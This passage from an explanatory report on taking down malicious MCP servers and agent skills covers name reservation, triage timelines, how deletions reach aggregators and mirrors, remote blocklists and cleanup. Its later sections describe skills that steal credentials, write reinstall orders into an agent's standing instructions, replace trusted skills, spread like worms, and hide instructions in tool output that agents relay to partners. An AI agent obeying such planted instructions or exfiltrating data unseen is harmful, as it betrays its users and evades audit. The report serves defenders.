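| MCP Registry | Whoever controls the GitHub account or domain in the name |

mctx, a hosting service for MCP servers, has the clearest reasoning. A customer's AI application connects to an address that contains the server's name, so a new owner of that name could intercept the traffic of former customers. According to mctx's *Slug Reservation & Cooling-Off Period*, no other user can ever claim a deleted name. The waiting period applies only to the former owner.

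Publishers on mctx can also delete a server immediately or give customers a 24-hour transition (mctx, *Enhanced Server Management*, 2026). The transition is useful when a product is closing down, but it would leave customers exposed to malware for another day.

A fixed waiting period protects all users only if they stop using the old name before it ends. ClawHub's 30 days would have protected the employee in the parcel-tracker example, who removed her copy 14 days after the delisting, but some people keep software installed for years. A permanent marker is safer for a malicious component because it keeps the name out of use and shows anyone who looks it up why the component was removed.

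Permanently reserving a name causes problems when the name belongs to a real company or project but someone else registered it first. ClawHub handles such disputes separately from malware reports. Under its *Org and Namespace Claims*, a claimant provides public evidence, such as control of the matching domain, GitHub organization or npm scope. Staff can then transfer, rename, reserve or quarantine the name, or refuse the request. An operator who wants to reserve names permanently needs a similar process for exceptions.

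In April 2026, contributors to the MCP Registry discussed when a remote address used by one server should become available to another. The registry's software refused to list an address that another server already used. stationeros (2026) proposed a change to the software, *fix*, that would let active and deprecated servers keep their addresses and free those of deleted servers. A publisher who restored a deleted server would get an error if another server had taken its address by then.

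A reviewer, pree-dew, agreed with the rule because people may still be using a deprecated server, so its address has to stay reserved. The reviewer then found that the software already followed the rule and that only the new tests might be worth adding. The complaint behind the proposal arose because nobody had marked the old servers as deleted. The proposal was still open on 28 April.

The rule lets a publisher who renames a product list the same server again. After a removal for malware, however, it could also let an attacker list the same malicious address under a new name. Because the registry doesn't check who owns a remote address, an impostor could also claim the address of a wrongly deleted server and prevent its real publisher from restoring it. But the registry's guide to remote servers allows several publishers to list one address. If the guide describes the current rule, the impostor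 could not block a restoration, though the malicious address could still return.

For malware, the maintainers would have to denylist the address as well as the name. The 2025 launch post mentions denylisting entries but doesn't specify whether this includes their addresses.

### One suspected skill, hour by hour

Suppose a marketplace hosts a skill called receipt-sorter, which gets 30 new installs an hour. Version 2.3 came out the day before the first report.

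| Hour | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A new account reports that the skill "did something odd" with passwords, without giving a version | Open a case and start a re-check |
| 1 | Version 2.3 directs agents to download a program from a web address registered five days ago. Nobody has examined the program yet | Quarantine the whole skill |
| 3 | In a sandbox, the program collects saved passwords. Version 2.2 contains neither the instruction nor the address | Revoke version 2.3 and freeze the publisher's account |
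| 6 | The publisher, reached through the project's own website, reports a stolen account. Login records support this | Cancel all access tokens, but don't ban the publisher |
| 30 | The publisher has the account back. Reviewers have read version 2.2 and the publisher's other skills and found nothing harmful | Restore version 2.2 and unfreeze the account. Keep 2.3 blocked, with a public explanation |

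The first report is too vague for a warning label, but it justifies an hour of investigation. The instruction found at hour 1 could still be innocent, because many skills install extra software. But combined with a new address and a complaint about passwords, it puts the chance of malice far above the 5% threshold. Quarantining the skill before the sandbox result prevents about 60 installs. If the program had turned out to be harmless, those 60 people would have waited two hours.

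Deleting the skill at hour 1 would not have protected anyone further, and the operator might have lost version 2.2 and the evidence against 2.3. At hour 3 the operator had proof that the program was malicious but no proof that the publisher was responsible. Freezing the account was right whether or not the publisher was responsible, because whoever controlled it had just published malware. A ban would have punished the publisher, who was the victim of a theft.

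If the publisher had not replied and two of the account's other skills had contacted the same address, the operator would instead have good grounds by hour 30 to delist all three skills, ban the account and reserve the names permanently. Erasing the records would still be a mistake, because affected users need to find out what they installed.

None of the automatic rules described above would have helped during the first hour, because ClawHub's February rule required four reports and PyPI's proposal required two, including one from an approved researcher. If the report had arrived at midnight and nobody had read it until nine the next morning, about 270 more people would have installed version 2.3. An operator without night staff could let a single report start an automatic scan, and quarantine the skill until morning if the scan finds a download from a newly registered address.

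## Making a removal reach copies and installed components

In the parcel-tracker example, one employee's copy kept sending delivery addresses to the thief for two weeks after the company delisted the server. Other copies can also remain after a delisting, and different people control them.

| Where the component remains | Why delisting doesn't reach it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Another catalog | It copied the entry earlier | That catalog's operator |
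| Package host, such as npm | The catalog only pointed to the files | The host or the publisher |
| Public or company mirror | It saved its own copy of the files | The mirror's operator |
| Remote server | The attacker controls the machine | The company hosting the machine |
| User's computer | The program is already installed | The user, the employer or an application they allow to do it |

### Copies that survive a takedown

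Skills spread easily because installing one means copying a folder. Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, but copies remained in other repositories, in aggregators and on the machines of people who had installed them (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). Li and colleagues argue that speed wasn't the main obstacle. An agent runs the files in its folder without checking whether the marketplace still lists the skill, so the marketplace has no way to notify it of a removal. A faster takedown would have protected later users, but not people who already had the skills.

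Packages come from a central host, but copies of them can outlast a takedown too. Google runs a public proxy for the Go programming language that saves published packages so that developers can still build their programs if the originals disappear. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) studied a 2025 campaign in which attackers republished legitimate Go packages with malicious code added. It identified 390 malicious repositories both by searching GitHub and by scanning the proxy's packages. By June 2025, 74 of these had vanished from GitHub, but a month later the proxy still served the packages from all 74.

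Bae and Yagemann also report that the proxy had served at least 99.4% of the 1,586 malicious versions whose repositories were gone from GitHub. This figure is weaker because they tested the proxy in July and GitHub in August, so some repositories may still have been online when the proxy served their packages. After they reported the campaign, GitHub removed 684 repositories and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions. Reporting it to only one of them would have left the other's copies in place.

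PyPI, which hosts many MCP servers, has a similar problem with mirrors. *IntelliRadar* (2024), a study of how to collect reports about malicious packages, found more than 1,000 malicious packages on mirrors run by universities and by companies such as Tencent. PyPI sent these mirrors no formal notice when it removed a package. One malicious package had over 600 downloads from the mirrors. In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), 72% of malicious files were last downloaded long after their discovery. Some of these late downloads may have come from researchers or mirroring software, so they aren't a count of victims. Both studies' figures also predate the quarantine PyPI introduced in August 2024, which may have shortened that delay.

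A company that keeps its own mirror of npm or PyPI must also delete the malicious version from the mirror, or the next employee who installs the component may get that version. The company also has to block the version, because the mirror could fetch it again if the original host still serves it.

### How a deletion passes through the MCP Registry

When the MCP Registry's maintainers remove a server, they normally set its status to "deleted" and keep its record readable through the registry's interface. Other catalogs learn of the deletion only if they request the right list. A copy of the registry's code on GitCode (2026), a code-hosting site, includes the rules that contributors set in February 2026:

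- An ordinary request for the list of servers leaves out deleted ones.
- A request with `include_deleted=true` returns them too.
- A request for everything that has changed since a given time, using `updated_since`, always includes deleted servers.

Each record also gives the time of its last status change. If an aggregator asks for recent changes without deletions, the software includes the deletions anyway. Reviewers agreed that it should return an error instead, though contributors may not have made that change yet.

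Model Context Protocol's guide for aggregators recommends keeping the status of every copied server up to date. It says aggregators "may prefer to remove" deleted servers, so they are also free to keep them. Whether a deletion takes effect downstream therefore depends on how each aggregator wrote its update program. If the maintainers delete parcel-tracker at 10:20 and four aggregators update their copies at 11:00, some could remove it while others keep it.

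| How the aggregator updates its copy | What happens to parcel-tracker |
|---|---|
| Reads the ordinary list and adds servers it doesn't have | It stays on offer indefinitely |
| Reads the ordinary list and replaces its whole copy | It disappears, with no reason recorded |
| Asks for changes but skips versions it already has | It stays on offer, although the aggregator received the deletion |
| Asks for changes and updates the status of each server | The aggregator learns of the deletion and can withdraw it |

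The first aggregator misses the deletion because it checks only for new entries. The third aggregator's mistake is easy to make because almost everything in a published record is fixed. A programmer may see no reason to read a version twice, forgetting that its status can change.

Replacing the whole copy removes parcel-tracker, but the aggregator can't tell a deletion from a fault. Bharti saw 778 entries drop out of the registry and return within 89 days, and this aggregator would have dropped and restored many of them. Its users also wouldn't be told why parcel-tracker had gone.

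Fetching changes every hour and updating each status is the best of the four methods. An aggregator should start each request from its last successful update so that an outage doesn't leave a gap. It should also compare its copy with the full list from time to time, because Model Context Protocol's moderation policy allows the maintainers to erase a record in extreme cases, and a request for changes may not show the erasure. At 100 records per request, reading all 72,606 version records counted in the August census would take about 730 requests, which a program can easily make once a week.

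Companies may take their lists from a subregistry instead of the official registry, so the subregistry must pass on deletions too. According to TrueFoundry's *List MCP registry servers*, the documentation for a company registry product, deleted servers are hidden by default but always appear in a request for changes, as in the official registry. A company that buys another product should test this by deleting a harmless entry and checking whether its own list changes.

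An aggregator can have good reason to keep a deleted entry, provided nobody can install it. SkillHub, which copies skills from OpenClaw's public repository, reports that it blocked downloads of five malicious skills and removed them from its search results, but left a warning page at each skill's address. A user who returns to one of those addresses learns that the skill was malicious, whereas a "not found" page could also mean that the address was mistyped.

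### The 2025 discussion about slow takedowns

A member of the team behind NuGet.org (which hosts packages for Microsoft's .NET platform) and the VS Marketplace (for editor extensions) raised these problems in 2025 in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a discussion on the registry's GitHub page. The team member pointed out that most users would get their servers from downstream catalogs. If a deleted server just vanished from the registry's list, those catalogs would have to check the list very often to notice. A slow catalog could keep offering malware, and the registry's maintainers would have no way to speed up its removal. The team member also asked whether the project would publish a log of deletions, so that others could track them without reading the whole list each time.

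A maintainer confirmed this description. Because the registry hosts no code, the maintainer thought that removing malicious code was mainly a job for npm, PyPI and other hosts. But the maintainer conceded that the project probably also needed some central way to handle removals. It had no long-term staff for this, so the maintainer hoped for automated or community reporting, or help from a vendor. Nobody had designed a deletion log, but the maintainer called it a reasonable addition to the roadmap. Another reply proposed keeping malicious servers in the registry under a label such as "malicious/archived" and preventing anyone from resubmitting them.

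The February 2026 change met much of the request, since an aggregator that asks for recent changes now receives deletions too. The registry still isn't a public log, because it shows only each server's latest status change.

Bae and Yagemann recommend a machine-readable log for Go that records the package, version and time of every removal. If the MCP Registry published a similar log, with the reason for each deletion and who made it, auditors could compare it with a downstream catalog and measure how long each deletion took to reach that catalog. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that registry operators pull compromised tools in a way that "reaches clients quickly". The MCP Registry's maintainers can't promise that, because they don't control the catalogs between the registry and clients.

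Aggregators may also have to revise their update programs if the registry's interface changes. The working group's April 2026 charter lists a stable first version of the interface as an idea with no date.

### How long a deletion can take to reach users

Suppose the maintainers delete parcel-tracker, and three copies have to be updated in turn. An aggregator reads the registry every hour, as the Model Context Protocol's guide suggests. The company updates its approved list from the aggregator every night. Each employee's AI application refreshes its copy of the company's list once a week. The nightly and weekly intervals are assumptions for this example.

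In the worst case, the deletion reaches each copy just after the next one in the chain has updated, so it waits for a full interval every time:

1 + 24 + 168 = 193 hours

That is about eight days. If the updates happen at random times, the average wait is half as long, or 96.5 hours.

This calculation assumes that every update succeeds and passes on deletions, and that an application stops an installed server when the server leaves the company's list. If one of the copies only adds new entries, the wait has no upper limit. If the application only stops offering the server, installed copies run until somebody removes them.

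| Change to the schedule | Aggregator | Company | Application | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 24 hours | 168 hours | 193 hours |
| Company reads the registry directly | None | 24 hours | 168 hours | 192 hours |
| Company updates every hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 168 hours | 170 hours |
| Applications refresh every day | 1 hour | 24 hours | 24 hours | 49 hours |
| Applications refresh every hour | 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 hour | 26 hours |
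| Company and applications update every hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 hours |

The weekly refresh accounts for 87% of the longest wait, so shortening the time between refreshes helps most. Refreshing every day cuts the longest wait by 144 hours, while reading the registry directly cuts it by only one hour. Security staff who hear of the attack can also delete parcel-tracker from the company's list by hand, which saves up to 25 hours but still leaves a wait of up to a week for the refresh.

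A company can shorten the wait by timing its updates well, though refreshing applications daily instead of weekly would shorten it far more. Suppose the aggregator updates every hour on the hour, the company updates daily at 02:30, and every application refreshes on Mondays at 09:00. A deletion just after 02:00 on a Monday misses that morning's refresh and reaches users 175 hours later, which is the longest wait under this schedule. Moving the refresh to 03:00 on Mondays would reduce the longest wait to 169 hours, but laptops that are off at night would miss it.

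These figures all start at the deletion, so the full exposure window also includes the time the component was malicious before anyone removed it. The Paperclip skills were malicious for 22 days before their removal. If the 193-hour chain followed, a similar attack could last about 30 days, and a daily refresh would reduce that to 24. When an attack goes unnoticed for weeks, finding the malicious component sooner matters more than faster updates. When defenders find it within hours, as they did with the attacker's PyPI packages, almost all of the exposure can come from the 193-hour chain.

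### Disabling installed components remotely

Chrome, Firefox and Visual Studio Code can stop extensions that users have already installed. The operator adds a malicious extension's ID to a blocklist, and the user's program regularly fetches the list and checks installed extensions against it. Chrome and Firefox disable an extension on the list, and Visual Studio Code uninstalls it. When Google disabled The Great Suspender in 2021, users didn't have to read a warning or know that the extension had a new owner.

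The agent skills standard doesn't define a channel for revoking installed copies, and Li and colleagues conclude that it would need one. The Next Web reports that anyone who had installed one of the Paperclip skills had to remove it by hand.

The maker of an AI application could still add its own blocklist, but it would need a reliable way to recognize a skill. Pandey and colleagues observe that people copy skills between repositories and revise them in place. A blocklist of hashes would catch exact copies but miss a copy with one changed word, and a list of names would miss renamed copies such as clawdhub1 on ClawHub. MCP servers from npm or PyPI are easier to recognize because each has a package name and a version number. The application could block a remote server by refusing to connect to its address.

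GitHub's "Registry only" policy for Copilot comes fairly close to remote disabling. If an employer removes a server from its list, Copilot refuses to start it, although a server that is already running may continue until the next restart. Also, the employer makes this decision, whereas browser makers decide for all their users. It is unclear whether any AI application lets a public marketplace disable components that users have already installed.

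A blocklist's main benefit is that it skips the chain of copies. If every application fetched a list from the marketplace once a day, the longest wait after a removal decision would be 24 hours instead of 193. The blocklist would also protect people who work outside a company and have nobody to update their list for them.

However, the operator can then stop software on computers it doesn't own, and a mistake would affect every user at once. In *So Microsoft Deleted Some of Our Packages From NuGet.org Without Notice*, Stannard, a software company's chief technology officer who had published packages on NuGet.org for nearly 15 years, reports that Microsoft deleted some of the company's packages without warning. Another publisher reported the same thing. The NuGet team traced the deletions to an automated vulnerability scan that had gone wrong, and introduced new procedures to prevent a repeat.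 If a blocklist had also reached installed copies, a similar mistake could have stopped software that people were already using.

Such mistakes do more harm when agents are involved. An agent that loses its payment tool halfway through a task might leave an order unpaid or try an unapproved one. An attacker who gained control of the blocklist could also use it to switch off security tools.

Remote disabling still seems worth having for confirmed malware if the operator limits its power. Two people should approve each addition to the blocklist, and the operator should sign the list and publish its reasons. Applications should disable a component without deleting it, so the operator can reverse a mistake and investigators keep the evidence. Company administrators should be able to override the list on their own machines. For ordinary vulnerabilities, a warning is usually enough, because the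 user may depend on the component and a fix may arrive soon.

### Cleaning up after a removal

If a component can't be disabled remotely, each organization that installed it has to finish the removal itself. It first searches its inventory for every machine and container image that has the component, including build servers and employees' laptops. A good inventory records exact versions and file hashes, because a search by name alone misses renamed copies.

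An inventory rarely covers everything, so staff should also search network logs. After the Paperclip attack, Zenity Labs advised defenders to check for the named skills and the related PyPI packages, then search outgoing traffic logs for requests to the attacker's server. A machine that contacted the server but isn't in the inventory may belong to an employee who installed the skill without asking.

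The organization then has to delete the component from its list and mirror, so that nobody reinstalls it, and then stop the component itself. Closing the AI application may not stop it. VirusTotal (2026) describes a skill called better-polymarket that opened a connection through which an attacker could control the computer. The connection could stay open after the agent finished its task, until someone ended the process behind it. Staff should therefore disconnect the machine from the network, save a copy of the component and its logs for investigators, and only then delete the component from the machine.

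The organization should next replace every credential the component could have reached, because, as Pandey and colleagues point out, an installed skill runs with whatever passwords, keys and files the agent can already use. Logs can't be relied on to show which credentials it took. Li and colleagues note that reading credentials from a program's environment settings leaves no trace in the file system. They also describe a demonstration by the security company Mitiga in which a skill sent out a project's entire code while the audit log stayed empty.

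Staff should create the new credentials on a clean machine, or the malware may steal those too. They also have to cancel the old ones, since a thief can keep using a stolen key after its owner has a new one. The stolen data may contain further secrets. A company that used postmark-mcp, for example, would have to look for passwords and private links in the emails its agents sent.

Deleting the component also doesn't undo its changes. Li and colleagues say that removing a malicious skill is therefore not enough, because an agent can't distinguish instructions the skill wrote into the agent's standing files from those the user wrote.

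| Where to look | What a component may have left there | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's standing instructions | Orders that apply to every later session | A skill that told the agent to reinstall it after deletion |
| The agent's settings | Commands that run at startup, or a new address for its traffic | Two flaws in Claude Code, now fixed, that allowed this through a project's settings |
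| Other installed skills | A malicious replacement for a trusted skill | A skill that swapped Claude's built-in skill-creator for a copycat |
| Messages from the agent | Instructions that spread the skill to others | The skill wake-up, which VirusTotal compares to a worm |

Comparing these files with a backup from before the installation is quicker and more reliable than reading them for suspicious sentences. The messages need a wider search. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a shared tool that returns correct data with hidden instructions inside. An agent summarizes the data and sends the summary, with the instructions still in it, to a partner organization's agent. If an affected agent sent material to customers or partners, they need to know which messages to check.

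If the component could run any command on a machine, staff usually can't prove they have found everything it changed. Reinstalling the machine from a clean image is then safer than repairing it, as long as the image and the restored files date from before the component turned malicious.
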